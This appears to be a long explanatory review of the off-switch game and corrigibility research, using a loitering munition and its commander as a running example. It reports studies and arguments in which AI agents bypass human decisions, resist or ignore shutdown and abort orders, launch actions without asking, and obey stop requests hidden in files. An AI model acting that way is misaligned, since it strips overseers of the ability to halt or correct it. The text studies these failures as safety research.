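The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. Running legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, so its expected payoff is positive. When the assistant asks about modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agrees on version 2.0. The overall expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No pair of strategies can achieve more, and reaching this payoff requires the assistant to sometimes bypass a rational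 human.

The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. When the assistant always asks, she refuses to let it run this code because it might be modern. If the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. This doesn't change her answers in this game, but Garber and colleagues note that a request can act as an implicit message.

Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can reduce deference. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The best assistant always defers to the human if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best assistant defers to her on one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. With this information, the two can run the code in every situation except the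 worst one, but only if the assistant decides some cases itself.

A sensor-rich munition and a distant commander may each have information the other lacks. The munition may detect exactly where the radar is, while only the commander knows which villages her troops have evacuated. The preloaded objective can still be complete and correct, with both sides having the value of a strike for every combination of these facts. Even if the commander would make no mistakes with the information she has, the munition may do better to strike some targets without asking her.

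### How a short message can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that a munition may defer less to its commander when it has a narrow communication link than when it has none. This can happen even though a link that transmitted everything would give the commander all the munition's information, so the commander could safely make every decision.

In a military version of their example, the munition sees whether the radar is in the east village, the west village or a field. The commander knows which villages, if any, are empty. If only one is empty, its people are camping in the field. If both are empty, lorries have taken everyone out of the valley. All 12 combinations of radar location and empty villages are equally likely, and the table gives the value of a strike in each.

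| What the commander knows | Radar in east village | Radar in west village | Radar in field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the east village is empty | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Only the west village is empty | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Neither village is empty | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Both villages are empty | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without any message, the munition does best by always waiting. The commander cannot tell where the radar is, so she permits the strike only when both villages are empty, and the expected payoff is 2.5. If the munition struck the field on its own initiative, the expected payoff would be about 2.46.

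Now suppose the munition can send one of two signals with its request, which is too few to distinguish three locations. If it always waits, its best plan is to use one signal for the east village and the other for the other two locations, which has an expected payoff of 3.25. It can raise the expected payoff to about 3.29 by striking the field without asking and using the signals to distinguish the two villages. With a third signal it could report every location, and always waiting would again be best, with an expected payoff of about 3.46.

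So the munition always waits when there is no signal, waits for two of the three locations when there are two signals, and always waits when there are three. A signal that distinguishes the villages helps the commander only if requests about the field don't make it ambiguous. To avoid that, the munition decides about the field itself instead of sending a request. When people are camping there, it makes a harmful strike that the commander would have stopped.

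These figures adapt an example by Garber and colleagues, who present it as a case in which the munition must wait less often to get the best result. With their payoffs, however, a munition that always waits does equally well. Raising only the payoff for a strike on the field when neither village is empty removes the tie. Their stronger claim then holds too. If the field is much more likely than the villages, and the payoffs are rescaled to match, the munition may wait in only a tiny fraction of cases.

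The best strategies also assume that the commander knows the munition's policy and draws the right conclusion from each request. Garber and colleagues considered a human who instead judges each request as if the machine always asked. A commander busy with several munitions could easily do the same. With such a human, the machine may still defer less when she knows more, and her extra information can also lower the payoff, which could give the machine a reason to prefer that she knew less.

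### Several agents

Petraeus and Flanagan expect commanders to direct whole formations of machines. Agrawal and colleagues asked whether agents that would each wait when alone still wait when acting together. They count a group as corrigible if it meets two conditions. Everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by changing its own move while the others keep theirs, and no equilibrium can contain an agent that strictly prefers not to wait.

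Whether agents that would wait alone also wait together depends on how the effects of their actions combine. They do if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Whatever the other agent does then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't change which option is best. This holds for any number of agents and any beliefs about the actions.

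Suppose instead that two munitions attack two radars, and that destroying both has an extra value of 8 because it opens the valley to helicopters. Each munition has a best estimate of 20 for its own strike, with σ = 10 and β = 2, so by the threshold for bell-curve beliefs it waits if that estimate is at most 25. Either munition would wait if the other had switched itself off. But if one expects the other to strike, its own strike will also earn the extra 8, which raises its estimate to 28, and it strikes without waiting. The same is true of the other munition, so both striking is an equilibrium.

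Agrawal and colleagues' main example involves two AI agents that each control an advertising campaign under one human manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both run, they share a budget, and the result is a weighted average of the two values. Each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off. When both campaigns could run, an agent that waits risks the manager choosing to run only the other one, which it can prevent by launching its own first. In the only equilibrium without random choices, both agents launch without asking.

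Drones in a formation could fall into this pattern even if their only objective is the commander's, provided each treats its own camera as reliable and its neighbour's as unreliable. If one drone waited, the commander might approve only the neighbour's attack, which the waiting drone expects to go badly.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because any constant bonus or penalty for joint action can make some pair of agents stop waiting, even though each would wait alone. They add that this failure is the norm under many other ways of combining values, though the paper's plots show it only for weighted averages. Deference is more fragile when an agent's estimate is closer to its threshold. A munition with a best estimate of 10 would still wait for the commander with a bonus of up to 15, while one with an estimate of 24.9 would stop waiting with a bonus of 0.2.

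In the model, the agents each choose once, at the same time, and without communicating. The human can choose any combination of the actions awaiting approval. With two drones she has four combinations, but with ten she has 1,024, and it is hard to see how a commander could compare that many in time.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) finds that deference in a group can increase as the human becomes less reliable. Its two agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, because they could be playing either of two games. In one, each agent has a best action whatever the other does. In the other, the best action depends entirely on what the opponent does, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game it is in, an agent becomes more likely to ask for supervision as the human becomes less likely to decide rationally.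 The paper computes this for particular payoffs, and the effect may be rare, but it means that training a commander to make fewer mistakes won't necessarily make every formation more deferential.

### Limits of the model or a refutation?

A defender of the off-switch game can reply that its theorems hold under stated conditions and that each counterexample removes one of them. Carey agrees that the theorems would apply to an agent whose prior and reward function had no errors. The defender can also point to the File Deletion Game, where the human's payoff is 1.75 with an assistant that sometimes bypasses her and only 1 with one that never does. If the payoff measures what she wants, it would be odd to call the assistant that sometimes bypasses her a failure.

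Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff may not measure everything the human wants, because payoff functions cannot express some human preferences. If so, an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff would be a concern. They also leave open whether games like theirs are common in the real world.

The defence is mathematically correct, since none of the counterexamples contradicts a theorem. It is less useful to someone building a munition, because the munition cannot determine which case it is in. Carey's faulty agent and the file-deleting assistant both calculate that not waiting has the higher expected payoff. The human benefits when the assistant acts on this result, but loses 50 when the faulty agent does and θ is 1. An off switch is most valuable in Carey's case, where the agent's calculation does not reveal the error.

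A designer also could not defend the outcome in the advertising example by saying that the agents knew better than the manager, because the outcome is bad even by the agents' own estimates. They would expect payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited, but they expect −0.10 and 0.10 in the equilibrium where both launch. Neither agent has miscalculated, and no human has wrongly overruled them.

Armies could use exercises to measure some of the conditions on which deference depends, such as how often commanders stop good strikes, how much of a munition's information reaches them, and whether munitions that wait when operating alone also wait when operating in formation. A misplaced sign in the munition's formula is harder to catch, because if testers score the exercise with that same formula, a munition that attacks the occupied village will score highest.

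## Philosophical objections and designs that do without uncertainty

In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to defer as long as the human can teach it something about its objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a capable machine would rather learn from people first and then act without them. Once it had learned all it could from them, it would have no reason to let anyone switch it off, and because it could foresee this, it might resist from the beginning. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

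### Learning first and acting later

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that thinks people want the universe filled with office supplies. It gives equal probability to blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so it concludes that people don't want blue paperclips.

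Suppose a universe full of the right item is worth 1 and a universe full of the wrong one is worth 0. The machine could now make red paperclips, yellow staples or half of each, each plan with an expected value of 0.5. It could also let the programmer switch it off. It believes people know which item is right, so it expects them to do reasonably well by that standard on their own. If it expects their efforts to be worth more than 0.5, it prefers to let them stop it. If 100 items were still possible, anything above 0.01 would be enough. So uncertainty seems to make the machine defer even to people it considers much less capable than itself.

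But the machine has another option. It can keep people away from the switch, find out which item they want and then make that item, which is worth almost 1. The argument for this option has five steps:

1. The machine is unsure which of several objectives is right, and it believes that people's behaviour depends on the answer. Without that belief, it could learn nothing from a hand on the off switch and would have no reason to defer.
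2. If people's behaviour depends on the right objective, the machine can work out the objective by watching and questioning them.
3. The machine is more capable than they are, so once it knows the objective, it expects to serve it better than they would.
4. It can do so only while it is running, so it prefers to stay on.
5. It can foresee all of this while it is still unsure, so it already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

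Designers might try to block the second step by giving the machine doubt that observation can't remove. But if people's behaviour carries no information about the objective, the first step fails too, and the machine has no reason to defer. Designers might instead make people's behaviour fit several objectives equally well. That behaviour would then be fairly good under all of those objectives, and a more capable machine could probably find something better under all of them. Doubt that remains after the machine has collected all the evidence makes no difference, because the machine then acts on the average of the remaining objectives.

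The off-switch theorem doesn't contradict this. Under the theorem, waiting is strictly better than acting only if the machine assigns some probability to the action being harmful. Here the action is the whole plan of evading the switch, learning what people want and then providing it. The machine doesn't know which item is right, but it thinks the plan is good whichever item that is. So Δ is zero at best, and it is negative if people might stop the plan.

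The same could happen in the valley. Suppose there are two radars, and the munition's software allows only for the commander wanting the eastern one destroyed or the western one destroyed. In fact a ceasefire has begun, so she wants neither destroyed and sends an abort order. Attacking one of them at random is worth 5 to the munition, and breaking off so that her artillery can destroy the right one later is worth 6. If these were its only options, it would break off. But it may do better to ignore the order, listen to the brigade's radio traffic until it works out which radar she had in mind, and destroy that one for 10.

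### Replies to the objection

The paperclip machine and this munition are obviously defective because neither gives any probability to what people actually want. Suppose designers include the true objective among the candidates, and the machine still refuses to be switched off. If it is right that staying on serves the true objective, people lose nothing by their own standards. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, perhaps because of a bug or because its makers selected it more for effective action than for accurate beliefs. That would be dangerous, but false beliefs are a danger in every design. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is largely the same as Carey's problem of wrong priors.

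This reply is correct, but it gives up what made deference attractive. People want an off switch because they don't expect to specify their wishes correctly. If uncertainty produces deference only while the machine is still learning, designers have to make sure it learns the right objective, which may be as hard as the original problem. Human error is a large part of the difficulty. When someone does something foolish, a machine can interpret it as a mistake or as a sign of unusual preferences, and watching more foolish behaviour may not settle which it was, so the machine needs a correct account of how people err.

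How much this matters in practice depends on how soon a machine would run out of things to learn. Until then it has reasons to ask, and even basic learning is enough for it to realise that people don't want to die. A designer with a reliable learning procedure could also run it in advance, inspect the objective it produced, and only then build the powerful machine with that objective preloaded.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a debate about the objection between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley works on assistance games. Russell objected that the paperclip machine is completely certain of something very bad, which could happen only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. He also treated watching people as an action like any other. If watching might do harm, for instance because the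 machine is blocking a railway line, the machine will ask permission, and if watching is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem. He also thought people could live with a small error in the prior, because if the machine's best available objective gives them 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they are probably still far better off than on their own.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring before it is certain, once the benefit it expects from more evidence no longer justifies the effort of getting it. From then on, it pursues the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can now state. He agreed with Russell that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them. But in his view, people would need to switch a machine off only if its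 rule were imperfect, and in that case they would be unable to.

The disagreement seems to depend on whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Russell's argument about asking permission doesn't rule this out, because it works only if the machine's candidate models include some under which its plan does harm. Carey's misplaced sign also showed that a tiny coding error can cause a loss far greater than 0.1 per cent. On the other side, Yudkowsky's prediction about every known learning rule is a judgement that he doesn't prove in the exchange.

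### Certainty from evidence and certainty from launch

From the moment it takes off, a munition with a settled objective is as certain of that objective as Yudkowsky's fully updated machine. That machine no longer needs people because it has already used all the evidence they can provide. The munition, however, is certain because its designers left out the alternatives. Its commander still has information that it lacks, so its certainty does not show that the objective is right.

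The last step of Yudkowsky's argument applies unchanged to the munition, because an agent that can learn nothing from an order has no reason to wait for it. His assumptions about very capable machines are unnecessary here, since the munition doesn't have to be cleverer than its commander or study her. His point about foresight applies to a munition that starts with some doubt but expects its own sensors to resolve it before the attack.

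The best defence of the fully updated machine is that it may be right to refuse to stop, because it has correctly learned what people want. A munition that has learned nothing about its commander's wishes since launch can't be relied on in the same way, least of all if a ceasefire began while it was in the air. Its staff have to write the right objective before anyone knows how the mission will develop, whereas the designers of a learning machine need a procedure that will learn the right one.

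The munition's designers can restore its uncertainty by having it treat the written objective as evidence of what the commander wants, as in inverse reward design. If that initial uncertainty is well founded, some will probably remain when the time comes to attack, because a munition that flies for 30 minutes and receives a few brief messages is unlikely to learn everything she wants.

### An assistant that listens and then ignores the answer

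Yudkowsky's machine has an incentive to learn what people think but not to let them decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that this can happen even in a single round. In his example, a personal assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob puts the booking's value to her between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks first and Alice's answer is always right, it books only when the hotel is good for her, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

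Now let ε be the chance that her answer misleads Rob, whether she wants the hotel or not. The expected value of asking becomes

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

and this drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A less confident Rob would tolerate far more. If the value ranged from −40 to 60, booking at once would be worth 10 and asking would be worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob would ask unless more than about 31 per cent of answers were misleading.

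The arithmetic is similar to that for a commander who sometimes errs, but some of Neth's causes don't involve poor judgement. The line may be noisy, or Alice may be lying, deceiving herself or sending a false signal for strategic reasons. Designers could perhaps make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Rob would then misunderstand people in other tasks as well.

In the off-switch game, asking means handing over the decision, so Rob can't hear "no" and book anyway. Suppose instead that Rob may choose for itself after hearing the answer, and that ε is 2 per cent. When it hears "no", it thinks there is an 84 per cent chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel. It still books, because a 16 per cent chance of gaining 45 on average outweighs an 84 per cent chance of losing 5. Rob loses nothing by listening, but the answer never changes what it does, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

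Rob's behaviour is reasonable if its initial belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, and Neth objects that they now have to write down the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. He repeats the argument with Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan and has some doubt about people's answers, it goes ahead without asking.

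Neth's other objection is that a machine may prefer not to learn. The theorem about free information covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Designers may have good reasons to build another kind of agent, such as a cautious one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Neth, citing the philosopher Lara Buchak, points out that such an agent may avoid evidence because of the risk that it will be misleading.

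In one version of the radar strike, for example, the strike has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. A cautious munition values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. It values an immediate strike at −30 + 0.8² × 40 = −4.4, so it prefers to abandon the attack, an option worth 0.

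The munition could also ask its commander, who permits every good strike but, because her information is poor, also 60 per cent of harmful ones. Her permission would raise the chance that the strike is good to 87 per cent, and the munition would then attack. Before it asks, the munition faces a 12 per cent chance of −30, an 8 per cent chance of 0 and an 80 per cent chance of 10. It values this prospect at −30 + 0.88² × 30 + 0.8² × 10, or about −0.4, so it abandons the mission without asking. An agent that maximised expected utility would ask, because asking has an expected utility of 4.4. The cautious munition leaves the village unharmed, but a defence system that treated firing as the safe choice could fire without asking for the same reason.

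Real machines can at best approximate Bayes' rule, and any of them can malfunction. An agent that knows this assigns some probability to updating wrongly on new evidence. Neth argues that any such probability, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

These arguments show that machines aren't guaranteed to defer, but they don't establish how often machines would fail to. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures are rare.

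### How strong is the case that shutdown is hard?

If uncertainty can't guarantee deference, it matters how likely machines are to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that the usual arguments for expecting resistance need much more support than they have. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that anyone has shown it is hard to build a competent machine that stops on request when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

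Staying switched on helps a machine achieve almost any single goal, as it does for the coffee robot. But Thorstad points out that a machine may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many of them. Concluding that such a machine would still resist shutdown requires assumptions about which goals it has and how it weighs them.

Thorstad raises a related objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it once Thorstad asks. The theorem covers the agent's preferences before anyone has made a request. The request may persuade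 the agent that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also be averse to defying them.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) concluded that a trained machine is unlikely to shut down in an unfamiliar situation. They assumed that it is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training, and for each such function that favours shutdown in the new situation, there can be many that favour carrying on. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because machines generalise from their training. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake, he writes, is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered an albino snake.

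This is less reassuring for a munition with a preloaded objective. If its only goal is to destroy the radar, it has no other goal to outweigh that one, and if the objective is settled, a request to abort doesn't change its beliefs about the strike. Thorstad's dog obeys because he has a preference that depends on being asked. Designers could give the munition a similar preference, but that would amount to an abort rule.

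Researchers building on Thornley's work train agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse whenever running longer would let them do more good. He calls losses of this kind a "safety tax" and wants better evidence of shutdown resistance before designers decide whether to accept them.

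### Putting deference above the mission

An agent can defer without doubting its objective if it values deference for its own sake. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores and adds them up with different weights. From the heaviest weight to the lightest, the agent scores well for:

- waiting for the human's decision instead of acting or switching itself off;
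- leaving the off switch as likely to work as it was before;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding irreversible changes;
- doing its task.

The deference weight is large enough to outweigh any gain on the other scores from failing to wait. Suppose a strike is worth between −100 and 100, and the task has a weight of 1. Weights of 403 for deference and 203, 202 and 201 for the other three scores satisfy Nayebi's conditions if every irreversible act incurs the full penalty. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting at once scores −1, so acting loses 2 × 403 = 806. The most that acting could gain is 404 from truthfulness, 201 from avoiding irreversible changes and 200 from the task, or 805 in total. The munition therefore waits even if certain that the strike is worth 100.

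Nayebi proves that in a single round the agent waits whenever it can, no matter how information is divided between it and the human or how often the human errs. In the File Deletion Game, always asking earns less than the best possible payoff. But Nayebi's version of the game also lets the assistant send truthful messages. If the assistant told the human which kind of code it had, always asking would earn 2, more than any strategy earns without messages.

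Waiting protects the human only if she uses the off switch well. Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy the requirements for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To prove that his agent benefits the human, he assumes that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown.

A real agent would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in one round is at most a multiple of the errors in learning and planning, and the multiple shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the narrow gaps in the radar example, an error of 0.1 in the agent's total score would allow a failure probability of up to 93 per cent, so designers would need much wider gaps. His definitions imply that his theorem for many rounds applies only if the agent values a payoff in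 the next round at less than a ninth of the same payoff now. This condition is very restrictive, since a munition that plans a route has to look further ahead than that.

The task score can represent a completely fixed mission, as long as the mission's value is limited. But if communications are jammed and the munition can't wait for an answer, it receives the same deference penalty for attacking as for switching itself off. The penalty for irreversible changes outranks the task score, and destroying a radar is irreversible, so the munition would probably not attack. Designers could treat the launch order as approval given in advance, but then the munition would have no reason to wait for an abort order.

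Fully updated deference doesn't pose the same problem for this design, because learning about people's wishes doesn't make waiting less valuable to the agent. But the deference score is itself a fixed objective, and it may be wrong. If the munition's software counts a forged message as permission, the forgery will score as high as the commander's real answer.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave a machine's existing behaviour unchanged and add a control layer around it. At each step the machine proposes an action, and the layer either "plays", which carries out the action, or "asks". At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust the machine or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the machine down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately prevented her from intervening when the layer plays, because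 they wanted to study what would lead an agent to accept oversight voluntarily.

The layer doesn't have to be uncertain about what the human wants. In the simplest version, the two share a reward that penalises unsafe actions and charges a small amount for each question and each act of oversight. Designers have to specify the unsafe actions in advance. In a simulated grid, Overman and Bayati set the penalty at 50 and each of the two charges at 0.1. Apart from a small charge for time, the shared payoff for a step in which the machine proposes an unsafe action is:

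| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Layer asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Because both sides receive the same reward, the layer can't gain by playing more often unless the human's reward also rises. Overman and Bayati extend this to some cases where the rewards differ, showing that the human doesn't lose if the layer gains by playing instead of asking. This holds when a single function captures how each side's payoff changes when it alone changes its behaviour, and the human gets no separate benefit from the questions themselves.

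They also prove that if the two sides have any safe way of working together, the safe way with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce the oversight penalty by changing its own behaviour without making the pair unsafe. But under the payoffs in the table, an unsafe arrangement can also be stable. If the human always trusts and the layer always plays, neither has a reason to change, because asking or overseeing alone lowers the payoff by 0.1 and prevents nothing. The players in the simulation avoided this arrangement, and the share of runs with violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. A busy commander whose munition never asks might well end up in it.

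Another theorem limits the damage to the original task if each correction harms the task only slightly. A shutdown meets this condition only when it is nearly the best available action, so the theorem does not limit the loss from aborting a valuable mission.

The design partly suits a fixed mission, because the underlying machine can contain the mission while the layer that decides whether to ask gets no reward for completing it and so has no incentive to avoid an abort order. But Overman and Bayati assume that this layer can observe everything that makes an action unsafe. When a ceasefire begins, nothing the munition can observe in the valley would prompt it to ask, and if it doesn't ask, the commander can't stop it. To use the design in a weapon, engineers would have to let her interrupt a munition that hasn't asked, which the model doesn't include.

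## Experiments with trained systems

Researchers could test the off-switch game's central prediction by building two systems that differ only in how certain they are of their objective. They would give a person an off switch for each system and see whether the less certain one interferes with its switch less often. The experiments published so far each cover part of this test. One group trained an assistant that is unsure of its goal, but gave nobody an off switch. Other groups told language models to stop in the middle of a task, but did not control how sure the models were of what their users wanted.

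### An uncertain assistant in Minecraft

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10^400, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of a house, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person builds. Both can move, place blocks and break them, and the pair gains a point for every correct change and loses one for every wrong change.

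The researchers did compare a known goal with an unknown one. A standard learning algorithm easily built the house when given the plan. Without the plan, it learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points. Uncertainty changed the assistant's behaviour but didn't make it deferential, because it was idle rather than waiting for anyone's decision.

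The AssistanceZero method uses a neural network to estimate how likely each type of block is at each place in the grid and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses both estimates to choose a move. In 1,000 simulated games with a model of a human builder, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house, and the builder needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent and saved the builder about four actions. Human players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0.

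The assistant also learned from correction. In one game it built the walls too high. When the person broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the other extra blocks itself. Jeon and colleagues want a machine to treat an abort order the same way, as evidence that also bears on its later choices. But the game has no off switch, and the assistant has no way to ask for permission.

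Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to the shutdown problem in a footnote. They tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that such an assistant could be dangerous because it might gain by keeping the person from placing her own, though they don't report this as a result. The danger would come from giving the two players different rewards, which is separate from how certain the assistant is. The comparison with the imitator doesn't isolate certainty either, because the researchers also trained the two assistants differently.

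Language models can also learn to ask. Overman and Bayati tested their control layer on office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without specifying which guests. One language model with 30 billion parameters chose when to ask, and another played the human and chose when to oversee. The first learned to ask, and the second to oversee, mainly at risky moments, and safety violations fell. However, Overman and Bayati replaced the off-switch game's fixed uncertainty about preferences with learning from experience. The model asks at risky moments because training rewarded it for doing so, and the experiment did not vary its beliefs about what the user wanted.

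### Shutdown in the middle of a list of problems

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

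The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that they should comply even if it interfered with their task, but fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

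These prompts vary how shutdown ranks against the task, so they work like the abort rules that a designer might write into a munition's goal. They don't make the model less sure that its user wants the problems solved. If anything, they make it more certain of what the user wants, and it stops more often. This is consistent with the off-switch game, because an agent that is sure the human wants it to stop has no reason to continue. But the result doesn't show how an agent would behave if it were unsure what the human wants and hadn't yet heard from her.

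A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself ought to have resisted more after hearing that. Confusion over conflicting instructions better explains much of the original result, though perhaps not all of Grok 4's resistance.

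Thorstad adds that the study used only one task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that most of the resistance came from a single model. The last point holds only for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, which an operator could forget to write, all three leading models resisted most of the time.

### Stop requests added to recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They took records of AI agents at work, cut each record at some point, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to reply as the agent. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. They counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

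The records came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. The researchers planned 63,000 tests, using seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the request and ten sampled positions. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of replies that did not comply. For the last column, the researchers hid 32 unauthorised stop requests in files and data that each model read, so a lower number is better.

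| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check | Hidden requests obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 |
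| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A low non-compliance rate does not always mean that a model stopped. DeepSeek registered a stop in only 71.5 per cent of its Terminal-Bench replies. In another 20 per cent it neither stopped nor did any work, for example because the reply was empty or misformatted, and the researchers left these out of the non-compliance figure. The rates also can't show that Grok 4.6 is safer than Grok 4, because Schlatter and colleagues gave their models a chance to interfere with the shutdown itself, while this test only recorded a reply.

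Removing the signature check raised non-compliance in most cases, and the models that complied most readily with genuine requests were often the easiest to stop with a hidden request. Weapon designers face the same trade-off between ignoring genuine abort orders and obeying forged ones. The results are consistent with the idea that authentication makes an order better evidence of what its sender wants, but equally consistent with the models simply following instructions from whoever has authority. The runs without the check also omitted the reminder about verification and sampled fewer positions, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

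Some models checked the signature, received confirmation and carried on anyway. In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after a successful check. A separate AI model classified the agents' stated reasons. The agent put its task ahead of the request in about a quarter of the non-compliant replies from those sessions that the classifier could sort. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, and most of those replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the check in such cases. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

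Comparing versions of the request comes closest to testing the effect of the objective. In one version, the agent learned that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes, so finishing had no further value. This version had the lowest non-compliance rates in all three sources, at 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 per cent. The rates were 1.5, 4.4 and 1.2 per cent when the agent was warned that it had nearly used up its computing budget, which did not suggest that the work was unwanted. Kimi took one such warning as a reason to hurry.

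An agent that cares about what its user wants would show this pattern. But the requests also differ in tone and apparent source, so Biyani and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive. Unlike a bare abort order, the cancellation message also gives the agent information about its objective. A closer test would hold the stop request constant and vary how much doubt the agent had beforehand.

The test also delivers every request, so it can't detect an agent that would have prevented one. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. For the same reason, the test would miss a munition that flies behind the ridge to stay out of radio range. Every goal came from the task given to the model, and the researchers did not test goals a model might have picked up in training.

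### Clark's test of the argument

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark also tested whether language models can derive the argument about settled objectives themselves. Clark gave eight models only the premises and asked what followed. The premises were that an agent has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, that people can override the agent, and that the agent gains nothing from being corrected. Using scoring rules published beforehand, Clark checked each answer for three steps: that possible intervention lowers expected success, that this holds whatever the goal is, and that the agent therefore has a reason to reduce intervention.

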